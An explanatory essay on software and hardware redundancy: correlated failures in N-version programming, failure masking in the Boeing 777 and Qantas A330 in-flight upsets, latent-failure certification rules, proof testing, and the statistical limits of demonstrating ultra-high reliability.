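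The individual programs were reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255. That is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level. Three or more programs should have failed together on less than one input, but they did so on 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

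A shared teacher or campus can't explain why the programs failed together. One program written at the University of Virginia and one written at the University of California, Irvine failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected if they failed independently. The programmer with the most real-time systems experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as other programmers.

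Some of the shared faults were errors of reasoning that anyone might make. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line from the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but a computer's limited precision can make their answers differ in borderline cases.

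Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. They suggest that testing and compilers may be better at removing one-off slips than shared misunderstandings. If so, the faults that remain when the programs enter service will be more alike than the ones programmers first made.

Majority votes among three of the programs still failed about 17 times less often than a single program. They failed on average 0.00004 of the time, although the formula $3p^2 - 2p^3$ predicted 0.0000015. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) paired one program from each university, where a pair fails only if both programs do. The pairs failed 30 times more often than independence predicts, but 64 times less often than the average single program.

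Both ratios are correct, but they can't both hold for other projects. Popov and colleagues imagine programs 100 times more reliable than those in the experiment. If the pair still failed 30 times as often as it would if the programs failed independently, it would fail about once in a billion demands. If it still failed 64 times less often than a single program, it would fail about once in ten million. Engineers have no theory for predicting which ratio will hold, so the experiment is good evidence that diversity can help but gives little indication of how much it will help on the next system.

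### The dispute over the experiment

The result drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avižienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the students in the experiment had followed a "casual programming process", that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Avižienis and Lyu pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six programs went through a stricter process. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

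In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults, when the question was how often programs failed on the same input. Two programs can fail together because of different faults in unrelated parts of the code, as many of theirs had. They found no sign in the published papers that the UCLA group had tested independence. In response to the complaint about diversity, they argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, which left programmers less room to differ than a short specification that stated only what the program had to do. On quality, they replied that their programs failed far less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates.

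The most persuasive point in the reply is that the result was repeated. NASA had organised an experiment at four universities, with Kelly among the researchers and a development method close to the one his colleagues recommended. The experiment produced 20 programs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, an analysis led by David Eckhardt of NASA, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. Here too, voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate, from 0.006 to 0.0002.

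Joseph objected that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if the faulty versions agree on it, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority went wrong in any way. This objection matters more for silent failures than for reliability in general. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is true of a flight control system, but a benefit agency would much rather have two systems visibly disagree than agree on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson also repeated the vote separately on each of the 241 results and got the same figures. Since each result is a yes or a no, two programs that get the same one wrong must agree, and a voter would pass on their answer without raising an alarm.

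The critics may be right that a stricter process reduces shared failures, but they had no controlled comparison to show it. Knight and Leveson claimed less than people often say they did. They wrote that the versions' failures were not independent for their problem but might be for others, and that N-version programming could still be worth using if nobody calculated its reliability by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

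### Hard inputs

Programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models this. Of all the programs that competent teams might write for a specification, a proportion $\theta(x)$ fail on input $x$. The value of $\theta$ is close to zero for most inputs and higher for a few difficult ones.

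Now pick two programs at random and give both the same input. On that input, the teams' separate work makes the failures independent, so both programs fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all the inputs $X$ that occur in service, the probability is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\theta(X).$$

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of the average failure probability. Uneven difficulty across inputs raises that probability by the variance in failure probability, which can't be negative. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

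Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, that each of two versions fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and that neither fails on any other input. A single version then fails with probability $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. If their failures were independent overall, both would fail together with probability $0.001^2$, or one in a million. They actually fail together with probability $0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0001$, which is 100 times as often, because a failure by one version shows that the input is hard and so raises the chance that the other has failed too from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

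| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs, if independent | With 1% hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two versions, both wrong | 1 | 100 |
| Three versions, majority wrong | 3 | 280 |

The pair still fails only a tenth as often as one version, so Knight and Leveson's result does not prove that diversity is useless. The argument also applies when one of the checkers is a person, since some cases are also hard for a human reviewer.

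A low overall failure rate doesn't make the versions fail more independently. Eckhardt and Lee consider a hypothetical distribution in which almost 99 per cent of inputs never cause a failure, no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail, and the average version fails on two in 10,000 inputs. Five versions would be enough to bring the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen when the failures are concentrated on the same few inputs.

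Extra versions can make matters worse. If more than half of all possible programs fail on an input, a majority vote will usually be wrong, and adding versions makes a wrong result more likely. Suppose the benefit agency's guidance is so misleading that 60 per cent of programmers would add up the paydays. In a month with five paydays, a single system refuses the weekly earner with probability 0.60. That probability rises to 0.65 with a majority vote among three systems and to 0.71 with seven. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting is better on average than a single version if no input makes more than half of the programs fail. They had no data on how difficulty is distributed in real software, so their numbers illustrate what can happen without estimating how often.

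The same mathematics applies to hardware when conditions vary. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* builds on a model by Hughes in which components are more likely to fail in some operating environments than in others. If two identical pumps are both weaker in hot weather, their failures will cluster on hot days, even if they share no defect.

Time since the last test has a similar effect. If technicians test both shutdown valves on the same day each year, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. Even if the valves share no cause of failure, both are then out of action at once a third more often than we would predict by squaring the average probability that one valve is broken. If the technicians test them six months apart, each valve is due for its test when the other was tested only six months earlier, and both are out of action about a sixth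 less often than predicted.

### Different methods on purpose

Staggered tests beat independence because one valve is at its best when the other is at its worst. Littlewood and Miller (1989) studied the same possibility in software. In their approach, developers work with deliberately different methods, so the versions no longer come from a single population with a single set of hard inputs. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ give the difficulty of each input under methods A and B, then

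$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two systems then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example with 1 per cent hard inputs, suppose that each method has its own set of hard inputs, still 1 per cent of the total. The two versions never fail together if the sets don't overlap, and fail together 100 times per million inputs, as before, if the sets are identical. For joint failures to be as rare as they would be if the versions failed independently, no more than one in a hundred of the inputs that are hard for A can also be hard for B. Even an overlap of one half, though, would cut joint failures from 100 to 50 per million.

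The benefit agency might have one system work from employers' wage records and the other from bank deposits. An employer's late filing then affects only the first system, and a transfer between someone's own accounts affects only the second. Littlewood and colleagues describe the same practice in aircraft, where instruments that rely on different physical principles estimate speed or altitude.

Nobody can know in advance how different the hard inputs will be, so Popov and colleagues advise developers to expect more joint failures than independence would predict. But they show mathematically that requiring different designs and processes, rather than only keeping the teams apart, holds up well in the worst case, even when developers don't know how reliable each method will be. Littlewood and Miller find the best way to distribute different methods among the versions for some systems in which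 one working version is enough. Their results are more limited for two-out-of-three voting, where any simple rule seems to depend on conditions nobody can verify in practice.

Aircraft manufacturers have drawn different conclusions about diverse software. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used it in the A320, A330 and A340, though the aircraft's certification didn't rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Each company used more than one type of processor. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in the safety-critical systems that used diversity. They regard this as weak evidence that diversity helps, since the software might have been just as safe without it.

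Cost was another reason to write only one version. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce and that people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. The gain in reliability will depend on how correlated the models' errors are.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

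Littlewood and Rushby proposed a way to multiply probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. Burns and Littlewood explain it in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. The system has two channels, and either can keep it safe. In a nuclear reactor, for instance, each might be able to trigger a shutdown. Channel A does the whole job and is complex, so its engineers claim only that it rarely fails. Channel B does just the critical part and is so simple that they can make a serious case that it contains no relevant fault and will never fail.

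The engineers need two numbers. One is $p_A$, the probability that A fails on a demand, and the other is $n_B$, the probability that B is not perfect. If B is perfect, the system can't fail, so a system failure requires both that A fails and that B is imperfect. Hence

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p_A \times n_B.$$

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

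The multiplication is valid because whether B is imperfect, meaning that it has a fault, stays the same from one demand to the next. If $p_A$ is already known, learning that B has a fault therefore doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. Whether B fails, however, depends on the input, and the inputs that defeat B may well be the ones that defeat A. The calculation allows for any amount of overlap by assuming the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

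Nobody knows $p_A$ and $n_B$ exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be connected. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the specification is sound, in which case A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect. If the specification is flawed, A fails once in 100 demands and B has a 50 per cent chance of being imperfect. Her averages are 0.00109 for $p_A$ and 0.059 for $n_B$, and their product is 0.000064. Multiplying within each case and then taking the weighted average gives 0.0005, about eight times higher. This is the same effect as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, with a doubtful specification in place of a hard input. The product of the two averages is safe to use only if whatever would make A worse than expected doesn't also make B more likely to be imperfect.

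Burns and Littlewood argue that this condition can be met for one type of failure, in which a control computer finishes a calculation too late. They would measure how long channel A's programs take to run, and add a margin because measurement may miss the slowest case. For channel B, they would use a simpler design and calculate an upper limit on the running time from models of the code and the processor. A gap in the measurements on A gives no reason to suspect an error in the models used for B, so they consider doubts about the two channels independent. They assume that the specified deadlines are correct. If a deadline is too long to keep an aircraft stable, both channels can meet it every time while the aircraft goes out of control.

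## How can redundancy hide a failure?

A redundant system keeps producing correct output after one of its components fails, so the people who rely on it may not find out that they have lost their spare. Engineers call this failure masking.

Suppose the program that compares the benefit agency's two systems releases the first system's decision whenever the second sends no answer. If the second system breaks down, decisions still go out on time and nearly all of them are right, so nobody at the agency notices. The next time a month has five paydays, the weekly earner receives a refusal that the comparison would have stopped.

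Masking is useful in the short run because claimants get their money and pilots can finish the flight. The danger grows the longer the failed component goes unrepaired.

### Four years with a failed accelerometer

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 (9M-MRG) was climbing out of Perth for Kuala Lumpur when its nose rose sharply. The cause was in its air data inertial reference unit, which measures the aircraft's movement and supplies the flight computers and the autopilot. The unit contained six accelerometers, six gyroscopes, four processors and three power supplies. By design, the aircraft still counted as serviceable after a component of any of these types failed, so airlines could put off repairs.

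Accelerometer number 5 failed on 13 June 2001, according to *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB. Most accelerometers that fail read zero, but this one could still produce high values. The reference unit detected the failure, stopped using number 5 and recorded a maintenance message.

Because of a software error, when the aircraft's electrical system shut down and restarted, the unit's start-up routine didn't check a maintenance computer's record of the failure. The software that prepared data for the flight controls therefore stopped treating accelerometer number 5 as broken. This made no difference until accelerometer number 6 failed, about a second before the upset. The software correctly excluded number 6 but at the same moment began using number 5's readings again, and it passed the resulting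 accelerations to the flight controls as valid data. The unit's position and ground speed figures, which also depend on acceleration, stayed correct, so it must still have had good data available.

The crew saw a low-airspeed message, and an indicator showed the aircraft slipping sideways. The speed display showed the aircraft close to both its maximum speed and a stall at the same time. The nose rose to about 18 degrees, the aircraft climbed from about 36,500 feet to more than 41,000, and its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pushed the nose down. When the crew tried the autopilot again, it responded to the same false data, so the captain flew back to Perth by hand.

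A status message showed the crew that the reference unit had a fault, but not what kind. Unlike Boeing's other aircraft, the 777 had no checklist for unreliable airspeed, because its redundancy was supposed to prevent such readings. The pitch and roll displays and the standby instruments were correct throughout, but the crew couldn't be sure which instruments to trust.

The maintenance record did contain a warning of an internal failure, which technicians could read on the ground, but the message was the same whether one component had failed or several of different kinds. A processor failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005, and neither failure would have added a new message. The message also did not require anyone to act. Boeing told the investigators that airlines decided whether to replace a unit in this condition "on an economic basis, not a safety basis". Only a status message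 in the cockpit set a three-day deadline, and on 9M-MRG that message came when number 6 failed. The failure of number 5 was therefore silent in the sense that matters here, because its record gave nobody a reason to act.

Certification tests had not revealed the software error because none of them combined an accelerometer stuck at a high value, a restart and a second large failure. Experience in service had not revealed it either. The manufacturer found four other units of the same type with two failed accelerometers, and reportedly none had produced false output.

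Redundancy also limited the harm. The flight computer compared the accelerations with those from a separate backup unit and used a middle value, which softened the first pitch-up. Boeing's analysis during development had concluded that this safeguard was unnecessary because the false outputs it guarded against could not occur, but Boeing kept it. At the time of the upset, airlines could fly a 777 with the backup unit out of order. Eight days later, Boeing advised them to stop.

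Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, accept that masking failures keeps essential functions going, spares pilots extra checklists and lets technicians avoid rushed repairs. But they worry that crews and maintenance staff may not notice the safety margin shrinking. When another failure uses up the remaining redundancy, the crew faces a problem that the manuals and training don't cover, because the designers expected the software to handle it. They argue that crews need some information about masked failures wherever designers can't guarantee that the software will handle them.

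Their case rests on one incident, in which the masked failure would have been harmless without the software error. If the software had worked, the loss of number 6 would have triggered a status message, and the airline would have replaced the reference unit within three days. Telling pilots about every failed spare would also give them more messages to deal with in flight. The case for telling maintenance staff, and for requiring them to act, is stronger. If the airline had replaced the unit in 2001, the system could not have started using number 5's readings again.

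### The Qantas A330 and the 1.2-second gap

The Qantas A330 that pitched down in October 2008 had three complete reference units, and two of them worked correctly throughout the flight. The third had been sending false data for only two minutes before the pitch-down. The flight control computers compared data from all three units but still acted on the false values. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) attributes this to a limitation in how the computers processed the angle of attack.

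For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, which one faulty unit can't push far from the truth. They handled the angle of attack differently because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways, sensors 2 and 3 could both be wrong by a similar amount and outvote sensor 1 when it was closest to the correct value. To guard against this common-cause failure, Airbus had the computers use the average of sensors 1 and 2 and limit how fast it could change.

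The computers still used the middle value as a check, comparing the three readings 25 times a second. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the discrepancy lasted more than one second, they stopped using that source of air data for the rest of the flight, without telling the crew. After the 1.2 seconds, they took one new average of sensors 1 and 2, and for that one sample they did not limit the change or check whether either reading was far from the middle value.

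This procedure worked for a lasting error, because the computers rejected the source, and for a single short spike, because it ended before the 1.2 seconds had passed. It failed if a spike of less than a second started the hold and another spike was present when the hold ended. According to the simulations that the ATSB describes, the false reading in the first pitch-down was 50.6 degrees and the correct one was 2.3, so the computers used an average of about 26. In response, two automatic protections against a high angle of attack moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' control stick inputs had no effect on the pitch.

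Each flight control computer also had two channels that checked each other, running software that separate teams had written from the same specification. The channels disagreed only after the nose had started to drop, and only because they sampled the data at slightly different moments. Control then passed to another computer that processed the angle of attack in the same way, and less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again.

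The reference unit's processor sometimes attached the value of one measurement to the label of another. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* explains that the unit sent altitude data labelled as angle of attack. None of its built-in tests checked for this kind of mix-up in the air data, so the unit marked the values as valid. Airbus had judged it extremely improbable that two units would give similar wrong values, but had not fully considered repeated spikes from a single unit.

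On both aircraft, software rejected bad data and later accepted it without an adequate check, after four years on the 777 and after 1.2 seconds on the A330. Airbus's redesign removed the 1.2-second hold. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* records that the new version also monitors each source for inconsistent or oscillating readings and rejects a faulty source for the rest of the flight.

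However, the ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this limitation of the original procedure had made an A330 or A340 pitch down. It concluded that such events were rare enough to meet the certification limit for their severity. Mike Walker, who led the investigation, told Flight Safety Australia that computer systems had undoubtedly made aviation safer, but that a more complex design can also add risk.

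### How long a failure stays hidden

A simple formula links the time between tests to how often a component is out of action. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of undetected failures per hour and $T$ the number of hours between tests. If failures are rare, the probability that a component has failed by time $t$ after its last test is about $\lambda t$. This rises steadily from zero to $\lambda T$, so the average probability that the component is out of action, its unavailability, is

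$$U \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

For the shutdown valve ($\lambda = 0.00001$), this gives 0.044 with yearly tests ($T = 8{,}760$) and 0.0037 with monthly ones ($T = 730$). The formula's result is slightly too high when $\lambda T$ is large, and the exact figure for yearly tests is 0.043.

With two valves, either of which can do the job, both must be broken for the function to fail. If technicians test them on the same day, the chance that both have failed independently by time $t$ is $(\lambda t)^2$, which averages $(\lambda T)^2/3$ over the interval. Adding a share $\beta$ of failures from common causes gives

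$$U_{\text{pair}} \approx \frac{[(1-\beta)\lambda T]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the results are:

| Tests | One valve | Pair, independent failures | Pair, shared causes | Pair, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 4.4% | 0.21% | 0.44% | 0.65% |
| Monthly | 0.37% | 0.0014% | 0.037% | 0.038% |

(The yearly total is slightly above the 0.60 per cent that comes from squaring the average for a single valve, because technicians test both valves on the same day.)

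Testing twelve times as often divides the independent part by 144 but the shared part by only 12. A single valve tested monthly is also out of action less often than a pair tested yearly, so an operator choosing between a second valve and more frequent tests may do better with the tests.

For a function in continuous use, masking one unit's failure makes the whole function fail more often. Suppose an aircraft has two independent units that each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, and either can do the job alone. If each unit fails at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour and inspections are $T$ hours apart, the probability that both fail between two inspections is about $(\lambda T)^2$, or $\lambda^2 T$ per hour. If technicians find every failure before the next ten-hour flight, the aircraft loses the function about once in a billion hours, which is the limit for catastrophic failures. If a failure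 can stay masked for about 3,000 hours, or a year's flying, the aircraft loses the function 300 times as often.

### Aviation's limits on latent failures

US rules used to allow manufacturers to certify an aircraft in which a latent failure, combined with one other failure, could cause a catastrophic accident. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened section 25.1309, the main rule on the safety of aircraft systems, from 26 September 2024. The changes apply mainly to new aircraft types. EASA adopted corresponding criteria in 2020.

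The rule is strictest about "significant" latent failures, which could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Manufacturers must eliminate these as far as practical. When they can't eliminate one, they must minimize the time it stays hidden, for example by ensuring that it is detected within one flight. An exception applies if the system would still meet the normal probability limits with the latent failure already present.

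Further conditions apply if two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that more fault tolerance would be impractical. Once a latent failure has occurred, the remaining probability of catastrophe must be "remote", or less than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. For each active failure, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000. According to MathPages, a personal website, this limits the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time. On that interpretation, a component that fails silently once in 100,000 hours needs an inspection every 100 hours.

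These conditions rule out designs that would pass if only the fleet's average risk were limited. Suppose a latent failure is present on one aircraft in ten, and the active failure that would then cause a crash happens once in 100 million hours. The average risk is one in a billion per hour, which meets the overall limit, but the 1-in-1,000 limit rules the design out because a tenth of the fleet is flying without its backup. Now suppose the latent failure is present on only one aircraft in 100,000, but the active failure happens once in 10,000 hours. The average is again one in a billion, but the "remote" condition rules this design out because anyone on an affected aircraft faces 100,000 times the average risk. A design that only just met both conditions would still have about ten times the risk the overall limit allows at the worst point between inspections, so it would have to do better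 on at least one of them.

Manufacturers must also list any inspections needed to keep latent failures within these limits, and those inspections become part of the aircraft's mandatory maintenance. Such inspections were already industry practice, but the regulations did not previously require them.

The new rule would probably not have prevented the upset on 9M-MRG. The accelerometer's failure was not latent in the FAA's sense, because the reference unit detected and recorded it. According to Boeing, the unit could meet its performance requirements with one accelerometer missing. The software fault was a design error, which the FAA does not count as a failure, so it would not have appeared in the probabilities.

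### Diagnostic coverage and proof tests

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, relies on automatic tests and periodic manual ones. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect while the system is running. A proof test is a periodic test meant to find the dangerous failures that the automatic tests miss, so that technicians can restore the system to a condition as close to new as is practical. If $\lambda_D$ is the rate of all dangerous failures and $DC$ the diagnostic coverage, a single component's average probability of failure on demand is roughly

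$$PFD \approx \frac{(1-DC)\,\lambda_D\,T}{2},$$

plus a small allowance for repair time.

The standard groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. For functions that must act no more than once a year, level 1 covers probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The table shows the result for a component with 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour. Its coverage values of 60, 90 and 99 per cent are the lower limits of the standard's low, medium and high bands.

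| Diagnostic coverage | Yearly proof test | Monthly proof test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 (level 1) | 0.0037 (level 2) |
| 60% | 0.018 (level 1) | 0.0015 (level 2) |
| 90% | 0.0044 (level 2) | 0.00037 (level 3) |
| 99% | 0.00044 (level 3) | 0.00004 (level 4) |

Automatic tests with 90 per cent coverage therefore do about as much good as running proof tests ten times as often. But the calculation alone doesn't qualify a system for a level. The standard also requires precautions against design mistakes, and a system without redundancy can't qualify for level 4, however good its diagnostics are.

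The formula also assumes that someone repairs a detected failure within hours or days, or that the system moves to a safe state. If nobody repairs a detected failure, it reduces redundancy just as an undetected one does. On 9M-MRG, the automatic test detected the failed accelerometer, but nobody repaired it for four years.

### What a periodic test can miss

A test of the whole system can pass despite a failed component because redundancy masks the failure. In January 2005, 9M-MRG's maintenance computer logged a message about invalid navigation data. The ATSB reported that technicians reset the system, tested it and found no faults. By then, accelerometer number 5 had been broken for three and a half years and one of the four processors for two months. Technicians can find a masked failure only by testing each component separately or reading the unit's internal fault record.

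A test may also be unable to reveal certain kinds of failure, as with the valve that closes in a routine test but not against full pressure. If a test can find only a share $c$ of the hidden failures, the rest stay until a major overhaul after $L$ hours, and the unavailability becomes

$$U \approx c\,\frac{\lambda T}{2} + (1-c)\,\frac{\lambda L}{2}.$$

Suppose the shutdown valve's monthly test can find 90 per cent of failures, and the valve is overhauled every ten years. The valve is out of action 4.7 per cent of the time, slightly more than it would be with a perfect test once a year. Nearly all of that downtime comes from the 10 per cent of failures that the monthly test can't find, so running the same test every week would hardly help.

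The ATSB notes that equipment with a transient or intermittent fault generally works normally again after a restart. A later test may therefore find nothing. The reference unit that sent the false data on the Qantas flight had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006, then worked normally after its power was turned off and on again. Qantas generally left a unit on the aircraft if it passed the required tests, and its fault database recorded a unit's serial number only if technicians removed the unit. This was normal industry practice, but it made repeated failures of the same unit harder to notice.

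Tests can do harm too. A technician may forget to reconnect a valve after testing it, and the mistake stays hidden until the next test or a real emergency. The valve may also be unavailable during the test. If a test takes $d$ hours and the plant keeps running, the unavailability is about $\lambda T/2 + d/T$, which is lowest when $T = \sqrt{2d/\lambda}$. For an eight-hour test of the shutdown valve, the best interval is about seven and a half weeks, which leaves the valve unavailable 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for monthly tests.

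## Can extreme reliability be demonstrated?

The calculations so far depend on knowing the failure rates. An operator with a few hundred shutdown valves can estimate their failure rate by counting, since a few dozen will fail each year. But failures that happen once in a billion hours are too rare to count before an aircraft carries passengers.

### How long a test would have to run

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, argue that a program can have a failure rate even though the same input in the same state always produces the same output, because nobody knows when the next input that triggers a fault will arrive. They call a system ultra-reliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours.

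In their main example, a system may fail with a probability of only 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures. This implies an average of $\mu = 10^{10}$ hours between failures. If engineers run $n$ copies at once and replace any that fail, the expected time until they have seen $r$ failures is

$$D = \frac{\mu r}{n}.$$

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
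|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such systems are expensive, and Butler and Finelli say that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten of them. One failure would also be too little data for a good estimate of the failure rate.

Engineers can instead count hours without a failure. A system with failure rate $\lambda$ gets through $T$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below $\lambda$, they need a test so long that a system with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

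$$T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95 per cent confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours, which is 3 divided by the rate. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) shows that the 3 becomes 4.6 for 99 per cent confidence. The 28 million flight hours that the ATSB cited for the A330 and A340 would have supported a rate of only about 10⁻⁷ per hour, even if the Qantas upset had not happened.

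Developers also learn from the failures they fix. Reliability-growth models use the times between successive failures to predict how reliable the program will be after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to below 0.001 as its developers removed six bugs. Each fix cut the probability by a factor of about four. At that pace the developers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but they can't remove a bug until it has caused a failure, and the last bug alone would take 340,000 years to cause one. For the six programs in the data set, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

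Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a system that rarely has to act. If the system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that rate would be no faster than running them in normal operation.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, shows the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, so the faults that remain are rare ones. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once every 5,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the record of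 earlier fixes puts no limit on how bad that fault might be. For safety-critical software, Littlewood therefore recommends treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the failure-free operation since then as evidence of reliability.

### Silent failures during the test

The rule of three assumes that testers notice every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood make this a condition of using these statistics at all, and silent failures violate it. If testers notice only half of all failures, a clean record of three million hours supports a claim of at most two failures per million hours, instead of one. If they can't notice a certain kind of failure, the record provides no evidence about that kind, however long it is.

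To be 95 per cent confident that its system gets fewer than one decision in 10,000 wrong, the benefit agency would need about 30,000 correct decisions in a row. It handles that many claims in less than a month. But someone has to work out the right answer to each one, and staff who rely on the mistaken guidance about paydays will mark the weekly earner's refusal as correct.

The test must also present the same mix of inputs as later use. If the agency runs its test in a month with four paydays, even perfect marking will not reveal the fault. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix must be identical, because one unfamiliar input can be enough to cause a failure. Some programs enter a maintenance mode when they receive a particular combination of inputs, which a client unaware of the mode may send by accident. One developer assured assessors that its software didn't depend on GPS signals,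 but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) go further in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, arguing that the underlying model is wrong for most software. The model assumes that every run has the same chance of success, but a program's stored information and its surroundings change from run to run. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure before failing on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each would produce a million hours of evidence without showing whether any copy can run for two hours.

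These are good reasons to distrust a careless calculation. Long tests are still necessary, because each reason means that a record without failures supports a weaker claim than the formula suggests.

### Testing for independence

The formula for voting among three programs seems to offer a shortcut. If engineers assume that the programs fail independently, they can use failure rates they are able to measure to calculate a far lower rate for the whole system.

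Butler and Finelli ask how anyone would check the assumption that the programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), and two fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. In a century of testing, about 876,000 hours, the expected number of joint failures is 0.09, and the chance of seeing none is 92 per cent. The engineers would probably conclude that the programs fail independently and credit the system with a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the real rate would be more than 300 times higher.

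Knight and Leveson could reject the assumption that programs fail independently because their programs failed together often enough to observe. Such an experiment can't confirm independence for ultra-reliable programs, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. Validating a more realistic model of how programs fail together would require the same impossible test. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a less demanding reliability requirement or give up on showing by experiment that a system meets the original one.

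They did leave open the possibility of a formula that needs only quantities measurable by moderate testing. Littlewood and Rushby's calculation for a complex channel backed by a very simple one nearly meets this requirement. Testing can measure the complex channel's failure probability, but the chance that the simple one is imperfect remains a matter of judgement.

### What prior belief can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives. If an assessor starts with no view of a program and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability she should give to its surviving another $t$ hours is

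$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To establish the same chance for another billion hours, a tester would need to have watched it run for a billion hours without failing.

An assessor with strong prior confidence in a system needs less testing, but her conclusion then depends mostly on that confidence. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, she wants an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure, but she can test it for only 1,000. She has to believe before testing that the system has roughly an even chance of running that long.

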